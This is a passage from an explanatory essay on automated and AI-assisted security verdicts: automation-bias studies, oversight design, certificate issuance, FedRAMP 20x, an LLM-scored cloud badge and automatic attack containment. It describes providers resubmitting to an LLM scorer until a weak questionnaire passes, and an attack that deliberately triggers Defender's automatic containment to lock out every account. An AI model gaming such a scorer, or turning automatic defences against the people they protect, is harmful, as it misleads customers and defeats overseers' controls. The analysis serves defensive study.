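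A reviewer who checks five files will probably catch wholesale copying but will usually miss occasional copying. Suppose the reviewer picks the files at random from a large firm and needs at least two copied ones to notice a match. If the firm copied half its reports, the reviewer has an 81% chance of finding two. If it copied one in ten, the chance is about 8%. Reviewers who pick the fastest engagements instead of a random sample should do better.

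Firms could also respond by varying their wording. Delve argued that clients using a fixed set of controls will naturally have similar reports, which is reasonable for descriptions of controls. The institute's list is more useful because it includes risk assessments and sample sizes. A payroll company and a photo-sharing app may both require twelve-character passwords, but they should not have the same list of risks. A firm could still change the numbers to hide its copying, so a reviewer also has to ask why the accountant chose them.

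In June the concern reached company boards, when Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, urged directors to question the reliability of cheap SOC audits.

### Privacy seals renewed without a review

Unchecked assurances predate AI. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to show that they followed its rules on personal data, and it said on its own website that it recertified every holder each year. The US Federal Trade Commission (2014), in *TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges it Deceived Consumers Through Its Privacy Seal Program*, alleged that the company had skipped this annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each review it allegedly missed.

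The Commission's case was about reviews that did not happen, which differs from the claim that accountants signed reports without testing anything. The difference hardly matters to a website visitor, because the seal looked the same after a missed review as after a careful one.

A simple program would have helped TRUSTe by removing each seal after twelve months unless a member of staff had recorded a new review. A hurried employee could still have recorded a review without doing one, which is roughly what DeepDelver accuses the accountants of doing.

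### What people do with a machine's answer

Reviewers who want to do the job properly can still approve a wrong answer. The clearest evidence comes from medicine and aviation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

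| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. There were only five of them, so that figure is imprecise. The study also had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

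An older paper, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared students who had a computer aid with students who didn't in a simulated flying task. Both groups had instruments to watch, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their accurate instruments contradicted it.

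At Larkfield, a draft that leaves out the contractors would correspond to the aid's silence, and a wrong "met" to its bad recommendation.

Auditors do not always defer to machines, however. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's accounting estimate. Auditors who thought the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who thought it came from a human specialist. The task was financial, and acting on the AI's evidence meant challenging the client's management. The radiologists had no such reason to resist a suggestion. An assessor might therefore accept a draft "met" too easily and dismiss a draft "not met" too easily, which would be the worst combination for Larkfield's customers. None of the experiments described here tested this.

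Better AI may make careful review harder. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading an audit file is a different task, but the problem is probably similar. An assessor who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 drafts has little reason to expect an error in the next one. If an AI system makes fewer errors, assessors could miss a larger share of them, though the total number missed might still fall.

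### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, while others require that a person be able to override the output or be meaningfully involved. Green argues from research of this kind that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They often fail to recognise which outputs are wrong, and when they override an algorithm they frequently make the decision worse.

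Green also argues that the rules can do harm. A requirement for human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output. In place of these rules, Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both for public approval before they start.

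Green wrote about governments, whose decisions affect people who cannot choose another government. Larkfield chose its assessor and can replace her, but the employers that rely on the result did not choose her, so the argument applies to them too. It also applies directly to the card council's guidelines, which let AI draft findings only if an assessor approves them. If the assessor rarely catches a wrong draft, requiring approval mainly makes clients more willing to accept the tool.

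Green's argument is less persuasive as a case for removing the reviewer. A person who catches a quarter of the wrong drafts still improves the result, as long as she doesn't spoil too many correct ones. A firm could also arrange its reviews differently from those of the radiologists, who saw the machine's answer beside each image from the start.

### Designing a review that works

One such arrangement has the assessor judge the evidence before she sees the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a version of this with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People who faced these obstacles accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who were only given explanations, but they still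 accepted some. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which may explain why vendors seldom offer them.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI help, had a more mixed result. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so judging first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. It did not take them longer, which is encouraging, but reading an X-ray takes much less time than gathering evidence about 100 security requirements.

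If Larkfield's assessor judged every requirement before seeing the AI's answers, the firm would lose most of the time it hoped to save. It could instead hide the AI's answers for a random tenth of the requirements and for the most important ones, such as who can change an employee's bank details. The results would also show how often the assessor and the AI disagree when neither has seen the other's answer.

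Planting known errors helps address the rarity of real ones. The firm inserts some wrong findings among the drafts, records how many the assessor catches and removes any that remain before release. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a related idea with 24 people who managed a simulated industrial process. Participants who had received wrong advice from the computer during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. They still did not check everything they should have.

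Planted errors only test whether assessors catch the kinds of mistake the firm plants. If every planted draft cites the wrong date, assessors will learn to check dates. The firm should also plant omissions, for example by deleting a group of workers from the staff list. Small samples also make the results imprecise. An assessor who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured success rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

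Reviewers also need enough time. Sixty drafts in ten minutes leaves ten seconds for each, which is too little for a review, however the process is designed. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that giving people more time made them less attached to an AI system's wrong answers when predicting students' results. Those decisions took seconds, so the study doesn't show how many minutes an audit firm should allow. A minimum review time also does nothing if the assessor spends it answering email. It may be most useful in contracts, because an accountant who has set aside forty hours for Larkfield has a concrete reason to refuse a platform's promise of a report by Friday.

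The remaining proposal is to keep a log of disagreements between assessors and the AI. No experiment described here tested such a log on its own. The nearest evidence is *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Participants held accountable for other things did not improve in the same way. This gives some support to the argument that a person should answer for a verdict, but it suggests that she needs to expect questions about whether she was right, and a signature alone does not create that expectation.

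Those questions could come from a log of the assessor's decisions. If earlier tests show that the software gets about 2% of findings wrong, then 1,000 drafts should contain roughly 20 errors. An assessor who agreed with all 1,000 has almost certainly missed some. Her manager can then review the evidence for a sample of them with her. The number of disagreements should not become a target, since she could meet it by rejecting good drafts.

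None of these experiments used security assessors, and most lasted less than a day, so they support trying the measures more than relying on them. A firm that plants errors and hides some AI answers would have its own figures within a few months on how many wrong drafts its assessors catch. Green asks for this kind of evidence before anyone relies on human oversight, and Larkfield could ask for it before agreeing to let AI draft the findings.

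## Security verdicts that machines already give

A rule that only people may give security verdicts would forbid some automated verdicts that the internet already depends on. Programs issue certificates to hundreds of millions of websites without anyone reading the applications, and browsers accept these certificates. Going back to having people review applications would be slower and probably less accurate.

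### How a website gets its certificate

A website certificate is a small file signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to sign these files. When an employer opens Larkfield's payroll site, the browser uses the certificate to check that it has reached a server belonging to whoever controls Larkfield's domain name. The certificate is not a statement about the whole company's security.

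Authorities used to check control of a name by what Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, called "ad hoc mechanisms". Their protocol, ACME, lets two programs do the whole job:

1. Larkfield's server creates an account with the authority, using a cryptographic key that identifies the account, and asks for a certificate for its domain name.
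2. The authority sends back a token, which is a long random string.
3. The server joins the token to a fingerprint of its account key and publishes the result at a fixed address on the website. It can instead publish a code derived from the two in the domain's DNS records, the public directory that links names to servers.
4. The authority looks up that address or record. If it finds the expected text, it accepts that the applicant controls the name.
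5. The server sends the public key it will use for the site, and the authority returns a signed certificate.

A stranger who asks for a certificate in Larkfield's name also receives a token, but cannot put it where the authority checks for it. The authority's program only compares two strings, which requires no interpretation.

The verdict also confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name. A thief who registers a name one letter away from Larkfield's can get a certificate just as quickly, and the verdict is correct because he does control that name. Visitors who take the certificate as a sign that the site is honest are mistaken.

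An attacker who diverts internet traffic can defeat the check by intercepting the authority's lookup and supplying the expected text. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on the rules, now requires authorities to repeat the lookup from several distant places. A software bug can do more damage because it can affect thousands of applicants at once. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, discovered that its program had sometimes failed to check whether a domain's owner allowed it to issue certificates. The bug affected about three million certificates, and the rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke them. It revoked about 1.7 million in that time and left most of the others in place, because revoking them would have broken working websites.

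Larkfield can watch the public logs of new certificates for any it never requested, which limits the harm from a wrongly issued one. Certificates also expire, and since March 2026 a new one can last at most 200 days. The Forum has agreed to reduce this to 47 days by 2029, and renewing that often is practical only because programs do it.

But making the test more convenient can weaken it. *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation* (Heurich, 2025) proposes letting an applicant leave one lasting record in its DNS instead of answering a new challenge each time. Larkfield could renew more easily, but anyone who stole its account key could also obtain certificates for as long as the record remained.

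### Extended validation

An extended-validation certificate also names the legal organisation behind a website. The certificate authority has to confirm that the organisation exists and that the applicant may act for it, using company registers, documents and phone calls. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require a person who did not collect this information to review the whole file for discrepancies. They also forbid one person from validating and approving an application alone.

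This rule is sensible for evidence of that kind. A program can match a company number to a register, but a reviewer might notice that the phone number on the application belongs to a different business.

Extended-validation certificates were not very useful. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained one of these certificates for it. Browsers at the time displayed that name beside the address, just as they did for the well-known payments company Stripe. The certificate authority's verdict was correct, because Carroll's company existed and the certificate belonged to it. But visitors wanted to know whether this was the Stripe they had heard of, and no person or program had checked that. Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying the company name in the address bar in 2019, after research found that few users noticed it.

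### Cryptographic algorithms and modules

NIST also lets a program judge whether a product carries out an encryption method correctly. A laboratory connects the product to NIST's server and declares which algorithms and key sizes the product supports. The server sends test inputs, such as keys and messages, and compares the product's outputs with the correct ones. If they all match, NIST lists the implementation as validated.

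For most of these algorithms, each input has exactly one right output, so two competent assessors could not disagree about a result. The test can still miss rare faults. If an implementation goes wrong on one input in a million, a test of 1,000 random inputs will miss the fault 99.9% of the time. A human reviewer checking the same outputs would do no better, though a reviewer who read the code might find the fault.

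The server also tests only how the product handles the inputs it is sent. A random key generator, for example, needs an unpredictable seed. The server supplies the seed during the algorithm test, so a product that takes its seeds from the clock in real use can pass and still produce guessable keys. The check on Larkfield's leavers has a similar gap, because it never receives the contractor's name.

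People therefore examine the whole cryptographic module, meaning the hardware or software that contains the algorithms. Laboratory staff test how it stores keys, who can use it and, for some hardware, how it responds when someone opens the case. Reviewers at NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then read the laboratory's report and decide whether to validate the module.

This review has often taken more than a year. A product can change several times in that time, and a company that repairs a security fault may have to choose between the repaired version and the validated one. By 2025 NIST was working with industry to have laboratories submit test evidence in a structured form that software could check, but people still decided on each module. NIST had also decided that validations under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, would stop counting for new systems in September 2026, which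 gave manufacturers another reason to submit modules for review.

Human review has missed serious faults too. In 2017 researchers found that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon produced weak keys, including in chips with security certifications. The faulty library had been in use for about five years.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP 20x, the newer path for cloud services that sell to US agencies, adds automatic checks to the assessment of a whole service. Teuscher's field report on the pilot, *Automating the RMF* (2025), describes the older method as a manual, point-in-time assessment that struggled to keep pace with modern cloud development. 20x replaces the long catalogue of controls with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of an outcome.

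FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut from 60 indicators to 46 in May 2026. The cut simplified the requirements less than it seems to, because ten indicators became ordinary rules, four on training were combined into one, and one on logins was merged into another. More than 150 rules apply in addition to the indicators.

The service's provider must build the checks. FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods for each indicator in Class C, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) equates with the former Moderate level. The second pilot had required automated validation of only 70% of indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Under the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, providers had to check machines at least every seven or every three days, and everything else at least every three months.

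Suppose Larkfield applied. One indicator requires automation to securely manage the lifecycle and privileges of all accounts. Larkfield could run one program that compares accounts with the personnel list and another that compares them with building passes, and the second would find the contractor. Two programs that both read the personnel list would miss him, though they would apparently satisfy the rule as well.

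Other indicators are hard for a program to check. One in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires that executive support for security goals be "persistently reviewed and demonstrated", and the two-method rule has no exception for it. A program can confirm that the board discussed security in March and that the budget rose, but executives who ignored every warning could still pass both checks.

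People make most of the decisions that follow. An independent assessor must examine every indicator each year, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells assessors to look at the measures themselves, including code where appropriate, instead of screenshots. Assessors should also question the provider's engineers and check the answers through their own research. FedRAMP's guidance to assessors distinguishes between the indicators: "Some findings come from direct measurement. Others require technical judgment." FedRAMP then assesses the application, and each agency still decides for itself whether to authorise the service.

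The card council has the assessor set aside the results of a client's AI and draw samples, but a FedRAMP assessor may use a complete set of automated results where they answer the question. In the pilot, the assessor also had to evaluate whether the checks were effective and complete, and whether they covered every listed part of the service. FedRAMP's approach is better for countable facts, because the assessor can spend her time asking who is missing from Larkfield's list instead of looking up eight names on it. The card council's caution makes more sense for a client's language model, because she cannot read its reasoning as she can read a short program.

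The results so far concern speed and feasibility. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions in its second pilot, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It granted the first authorisations on 6 March and six more by 27 April. Participants had to have passed the first pilot or offer a prioritised service, such as compliance software, so they probably found automation easier than most providers would. Reviews went faster when providers defined what counted as a failure and when assessors had reviewed the checking code. A good user interface also helped, which suggests people were still reading the submissions. Assessors complained that they did not know how deeply to test.

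FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under 20x on 2 November 2026. It is too early to know whether services certified this way suffer fewer breaches, or how often the automatic checks pass a control that has failed.

### The Defense Department's Software Fast Track

In spring 2025 the US Defense Department announced the Software Fast Track, or SWFT, to speed up its approval of commercial software. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, said a supplier would upload evidence about its security and a list of the components in its software, which an outside firm would have verified. AI tools would review the upload instead of a person, and software that met the requirements would receive a provisional authorisation.

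That would go further than FedRAMP 20x, because a machine would take the step that federal guidance reserves for an authorising official. An official could still make the decision by setting the conditions in advance and taking responsibility for every product that met them. The department's early announcements did not make clear whether an official would also look at each case.

A simple program could do parts of the review, such as comparing the component list with a public database of known flaws and reporting each match. Whether a flaw matters depends on how the product uses the component, and how much risk to accept depends on what the military wants the product for. In 2025 the department asked companies how AI could help with the review, which shows official interest in machine verdicts. However, the department does not appear to have published error rates or the number of products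 approved in this way, so SWFT is not evidence that such verdicts work.

### A language model that awards a badge

In June 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a non-profit that writes cloud security standards, launched Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to score cloud providers' answers to a questionnaire about their own security. Providers complete the questionnaire for Level 1 of STAR, the alliance's public registry of cloud providers and their assurances. The model scores each answer against the alliance's guidance, and a provider that passes earns a badge on the registry. The announcement does not mention anyone reviewing the score before the badge is awarded.

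The Cloud Security Alliance has described the badge in several ways. At launch, it promised assurance that a provider had completed the questionnaire with care and "achieved a robust security baseline". For a later version covering AI services, it referred to benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity" (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). Troy Leach, the alliance's chief strategy officer, told *The AI Exchange* that the tool reviews questionnaires for "accuracy of completion" (Malone, 2025).

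The modest descriptions fit the evidence better because the model scores what the provider wrote. Larkfield's answer about leavers could be clear and complete but still false for contractors.

A provider can also try again, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry* offers up to ten scoring attempts within a year for $595, or free for corporate members. Suppose a questionnaire that deserves to fail has a 10% chance of passing on any one attempt because the model's scores vary. If the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real variation could be much smaller, but the alliance's announcement calls the scoring accurate without giving an error rate. The model also returns detailed feedback, which the provider may use between attempts to improve its security, as the alliance hopes, or only to reword its answers.

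The Cloud Security Alliance limits how much depends on the badge. Its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* still requires a third-party audit for Level 2. AI services at that level must also pass the automated scoring, so the model adds a requirement without replacing the auditor. This is a reasonable use, since a model that rejects vague answers saves the auditor from reading them.

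### What makes a machine's verdict trustworthy

Domain certificates and algorithm tests use fixed-rule programs, not language models, and have earned trust for reasons that have little to do with artificial intelligence.

| Verdict | What it claims | Does the test have a definite answer? | Is the result repeatable? | What happens if it is wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain certificate | The applicant controls a name | Yes | Yes, unless someone interferes with the network | The authority revokes it within days, or it expires |
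| Algorithm validation | The code gives correct outputs | Yes, for the inputs tested | Yes | NIST can withdraw it, but products remain in use |
| FedRAMP 20x check | An outcome holds at present | For some indicators | Yes, if a fixed-rule program runs it | A later check or the yearly assessment may expose it |
| Valid-AI-ted badge | The written answers meet a benchmark | No | Not established | The provider's customers may never find out |

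A narrow claim can have a definite test. The authority claims only that someone controls a name, so it can test its whole claim. No such test exists for "Larkfield is secure", and "Larkfield manages access appropriately" can be tested only after someone decides what is appropriate.

The program also needs to examine the subject of its verdict directly. ACME checks the website and NIST's server checks the product's outputs, but Valid-AI-ted checks a description written by someone who wants the badge. A fixed-rule program reading the same questionnaire would have the same weakness.

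Repeatable results let other people find mistakes. If NIST's server rejected a correct output, the manufacturer could run the calculation again and prove the mistake. A provider that disputes a language model's score of 62 can get a second score, perhaps 68, and still not know which is right. Leach warns that generative AI is "inherently probabilistic" and advises firms to test each new model against a fixed set of questions. Such a test would reveal a change in the model's behaviour but could not show that the original answers were correct.

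Quick revocation matters most when the facts can change after the verdict. Larkfield could sell its domain tomorrow, so a certificate needs an early expiry date. A tested version of an algorithm stays the same, so NIST can manage with slower withdrawal. Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the error. Larkfield can do this through the public logs, but a customer looking at a badge cannot see the contractor's account.

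A language model can still help build a system that meets these conditions. It could draft the program that compares Larkfield's accounts with its building passes, and an engineer could test it once before it starts running every night. The nightly verdict would then come from fixed rules that anyone could inspect.

### Cost, speed and continuous checking

In *Valid-AI-ted*, Reavis (2025), the alliance's chief executive, argues for extending AI review to ISO/IEC 27001, PCI DSS and FedRAMP 20x, and eventually for having it judge evidence from live systems continuously. He says a model can review the more than 4,000 assessments in the alliance's registry uniformly and give feedback in minutes instead of weeks.

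The cost argument for machine scores is strong for small companies. Many of them will never pay for an audit, so the realistic alternative to a score is a questionnaire that nobody checks. At Level 2, the alliance's certificate fee alone runs from €600 to €12,000, depending on the number of employees, and the audit costs extra. A score is cheaper, but a customer who accepted the badge in place of an audit would give up the examination of the provider's systems.

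Continuous checking has the clearest advantage. If a control is tested once a year and fails on a random day, the failure goes unnoticed for six months on average. Testing every three days reduces that to a day and a half. No human assessor could test that often, and there is little reason to ask one to do so for settings and account lists.

The advantage shrinks when the test is unreliable. Checking 46 indicators every three days produces about 5,600 results a year. If 1% are false alarms, Larkfield's staff have 56 to investigate. With a fixed-rule program, they can trace a false alarm to its cause and repair the rule. A language model judging adequacy may raise a different false alarm next time, and staff who see enough false alarms will start to ignore real ones.

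Adequacy also changes more slowly than settings do. The question of whether Larkfield's managers review access carefully enough needs a good answer once or twice a year, and again whenever the company changes how it hires people, rather than a new answer every three days. Speed matters less here, although a quick first reading could still help the assessor decide where to look.

Supporters of automation can argue that many judgements of adequacy are needed only because a requirement is vague. If a standard required managers to review every account, including contractors' accounts, every 90 days, a program could check most of that requirement. This is a good argument, and standards bodies should probably write more requirements this specific. But the judgement then moves to the people who write the standard, who must choose one interval for companies as different as a payroll company and a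 photo-sharing app.

FedRAMP mostly lets each provider decide how to reach an outcome. It proposed that providers record "clear pass/fail criteria" for each indicator, which would make the checks definite without imposing the same rule on every company. But Larkfield would then set its own pass mark. If it allowed ten days to close an account, its program would correctly report a pass for the contractor's account, which was closed in nine, but an assessor would still have to ask why a payroll company needs ten days.

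## Automatic actions on a client's systems

A nightly program that finds a former contractor's open account at Larkfield could also close it. Security products already take such steps during attacks, and some vendors want to automate routine repairs as well. For example, the Help Net Security opinion piece favoring automated compliance describes a platform that finds unapproved software and removes or quarantines it according to the client's policy.

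### From an alert to an action

An automatic response usually has six steps. Software detects suspicious activity, estimates how likely an attack is, chooses a response, checks that the client permits it and carries it out. A person or the software may later reverse it.

Microsoft has published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company that uses Microsoft's Defender security product. Between 08:30 and 09:22 one morning, someone at QNET opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's website. At 09:23:20, two detectors raised alerts, one for suspicious commands and the other for a pattern of activity typical of real attacks.

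Defender took the next 102 seconds to combine the alerts and select a response. It found malicious code running on one computer and no sign that the attacker had reached others, so it chose to isolate that computer from the network. Starting the isolation took 14 more seconds, and completing it took 12. No analyst approved anything in those 128 seconds, because QNET had given permission in advance by running Defender with automatic responses switched on.

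The isolated computer could still exchange data with Defender, so analysts could investigate it remotely. This kind of isolation ends automatically after a limited time, unless an analyst ends it sooner. At launch, Microsoft offered it only for workstations, where a mistake usually affects one person.

The example advertises a new function, and the 128 seconds are counted from the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the user could have opened the file up to 53 minutes before that alert. A faster response would not shorten that delay, which depends on detection.

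Microsoft states that it keeps the confidence of containment actions at 99% or higher. Confidence here means precision, the share of actions that respond to a real attack. At 99%, about ten of every 1,000 actions would hit a harmless computer or account. Before Microsoft lets a new detector act, it runs the detector in an audit mode to check its quality. The 99% figure comes from Microsoft's own data and does not measure how many attacks Defender misses.

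An average also doesn't show how likely any single alert is to be real. If 98% of actions follow alerts that are 99.9% likely to be real, and the other 2% follow alerts that are only 55% likely to be real, the average is 99%. A Larkfield engineer who logs in from abroad to fix the payment run would probably trigger one of the 55% alerts.

### Reversibility, reach and urgency

A client has more reason to allow an automatic action if someone can undo it, it affects few people, and waiting for approval would be harmful. Six common actions differ widely on these points.

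| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Urgency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolating a laptop | High: an analyst can reconnect it in minutes | One person | High during an attack |
| Disabling an account | Access returns quickly, but missed work may not | One person, or every process that uses the account | High if a thief is using it |
| Blocking traffic | High, once someone identifies the block | One address, or a whole office or service | High if data is leaving |
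| Patching a server | Partial: an update can change stored data | Everyone who uses the server | Usually hours to weeks |
| Loosening a firewall rule | The setting is easy to restore; an intrusion is not | Every system behind the rule | Usually low |
| Deleting data | None without a separate backup | Everyone who needs the data | Almost none |

How many people an action affects depends on the client as much as on the action. If the provider disables a sales assistant's account, one person waits for help, but the same command delays thousands of salaries if it disables the account that submits Larkfield's payment files.

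Loosening a firewall rule can do lasting damage even though an engineer can restore the setting in seconds, because restoring it does not remove an intruder who entered while the rule was loose. The error is also hard to notice because, unlike a rule that blocks people's work, a rule that is too loose draws no complaints until it harms the client.

Patching needs more thought than containment because the right decision varies by server. An update to a test machine can go ahead automatically, since a failure would waste only an afternoon of someone's work. The same update on Larkfield's payroll server on the 27th could prevent the next day's payments, but postponing it to the 29th would leave a known flaw exposed for two more days. An engineer who knows the date of the payment run could make this decision easily, and so could software if Larkfield had supplied that date.

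Deletion is rarely urgent. Software can quarantine a file that looks malicious, which stops it from running and lets an analyst restore it if the alert was false.

### How fast attackers move

The main argument for acting without approval is that a person may answer too late. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, defines breakout time as the time from an attacker's first access to their movement onto another system. It reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The average attacker was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attacker started sending data out within four minutes.

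If Larkfield's provider needs 15 minutes to wake a manager and get an answer, it could still stop an attacker who takes 29 minutes, provided it detected him at once. It would be too late in the four-minute case. Even QNET's automatic response, at 128 seconds, would be too slow to stop the 27-second attacker. The 29-minute average also doesn't show how many attackers could be stopped with a 15-minute answer. Most intrusions might take around half an hour, or a few very slow ones might be raising the average.

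CrowdStrike sells fast automated defences, so it benefits if clients worry about the speed of attacks. But its figures come from intrusions it has investigated, which makes them better evidence than Help Net Security's anecdote about an unnamed company that lost its data in seven minutes.

These times support automatic containment much more strongly than automatic patching, where the delay that matters is usually hours or days. CrowdStrike also reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, presumably counting only those that attackers exploited at all. A patch rarely exists at that point, so faster patching would not have stopped most of these attacks, but isolating the affected computer might have limited them.

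### When acting is cheaper than waiting

A short calculation shows how certain the software should be before it acts. Let p be the probability that an alert reflects a real attack. H is the harm avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and C is the cost of a wrongful action. Waiting has an expected cost of p × H, because the harm occurs only if the attack is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the action is wrongful only if there is no attack. Acting is cheaper when

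p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(H + C).

Suppose H is $200,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $5,000, the threshold is 5,000/205,000, or about 2.4%. If wrongly shutting off a critical server costs $2 million, the threshold rises to 91%. At 2.4%, the client accepts 40 false alarms for each real attack, because 40 wrongful isolations cost $200,000, the same amount that one correct isolation saves.

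The result depends heavily on the values, as two changes to these examples show.

| Situation | H | C | Act if the probability exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laptop | $200,000 | $5,000 | 2.4% |
| Laptop, with an analyst who answers in minutes | $10,000 | $5,000 | 33% |
| Critical server | $200,000 | $2 million | 91% |
| Critical server holding data worth more to a thief | $2 million | $2 million | 50% |

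The threshold is higher when the analyst responds quickly, because H covers only the harm done while the software waits for her. A provider with good night staff therefore needs automatic action less than one whose clients do not respond until nine in the morning. The last row matters because servers that are expensive to stop are often expensive to lose too, so 91% may be too cautious for many servers.

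Only the client can set these values. The provider can estimate p from the login records, but it sees the same payment account on the 12th and the 28th and may not know that one of those days is payday. Larkfield knows when payday is and can decide what missing it would cost. A rough estimate is usually enough, since doubling C for the laptop only moves the threshold from 2.4% to 4.8%.

For the login at ten past two on the 28th, the threshold is about 2% if Larkfield puts the cost of a missed payday at $900,000, or $50 for each of 18,000 employees, and a thief could take the whole $45 million payment run. Under the formula, the provider would disable the account even if 19 out of 20 such alerts were false. Few managers would accept 19 missed paydays for each theft prevented. However, the banks might recover part of a theft, which would lower H and raise the threshold.

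There may also be a less disruptive response. The provider could hold the payment file until six o'clock while it keeps calling Larkfield's engineers. If the banks could still pay everyone that day, the delay would give most of the protection with a small fraction of the disruption. The formula compares one action with waiting, so its usefulness depends on which action someone enters.

Precision of 99% is enough for either of the original examples. With H at $200,000, C would have to exceed $19.8 million to push the threshold above 99%. But the threshold applies to each alert, not to the product's average precision. An alert with a 55% chance of being correct justifies isolating the laptop but not shutting off the server, even if the product's average precision is 99%.

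### Containment without asking

Microsoft calls the Defender function that acted at QNET "automatic attack disruption". Besides isolating a computer, it can disable a user's account or make other protected devices refuse connections from a suspicious device or user. Refusing a user's connections is milder than disabling the account, because the account still exists in the client's login system and only the protected devices reject it. Another function, "predictive shielding", hardens systems that the attacker has not reached but is likely to try next. The chance that any particular system is next must be lower than the chance that an attack is under way, so these measures should also do less harm if they turn out to be unnecessary.

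Administrators set a level of automation for each group of devices. Microsoft explains that the middle level, "Semi", also lets attack disruption act without manual approval, although the name could suggest otherwise. To prevent that, an administrator has to set the group to no automated response, which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices. The client can also exclude particular accounts, devices and network addresses. Larkfield might exclude its payment account on the 28th, but the exclusion would also protect a thief who had taken over that account.

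An analyst can reverse an action by selecting the contained device or account on the incident page and releasing it, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Other software can also reverse it by accident. Microsoft warns that a program that regularly enables the accounts of all active employees could reactivate one that Defender has just disabled. Larkfield's link between its personnel and login systems could do this if it opened accounts as well as closing them. A thief using a current employee's login would then regain access at the next update.

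An attacker can also trigger automatic containment deliberately so that the defence itself locks people out, a technique Enriquez (2026) describes in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that he tested it by building a network with 18 user accounts and imitating an attacker working through several of them. Once Defender's confidence was high enough, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

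The test used a small, purpose-built network, so it does not show how easily the technique would work against a large company with carefully chosen exclusions. Microsoft did not comment on the paper, but it told CSO Online that clients should keep the function on, adjust it by group and exclude what they need to, because switching it off raises their risk.

The experiment shows a problem that better detection cannot solve. Defender had good reason to conclude that an attack was in progress, so its response would count as correct in a precision figure, but the response caused the damage the attacker wanted. The threshold formula also omits this damage, because it counts harm from acting only when there is no attack. A client has to subtract the damage done by the response from H, which may make H negative if the response locks out everyone who could repair the system.

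Microsoft says staff can undo every action, but that also requires somebody to still have a working administrator's account. Larkfield could keep one emergency account outside automatic containment, with its password in a safe. An attacker would want that account, so Larkfield should treat any login to it as a possible attack.

Automatic action can also confuse the people it is meant to help. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender was responsible, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. The containment worked, but a clear message to the analysts might have prevented the escalation.

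### A client-selected response

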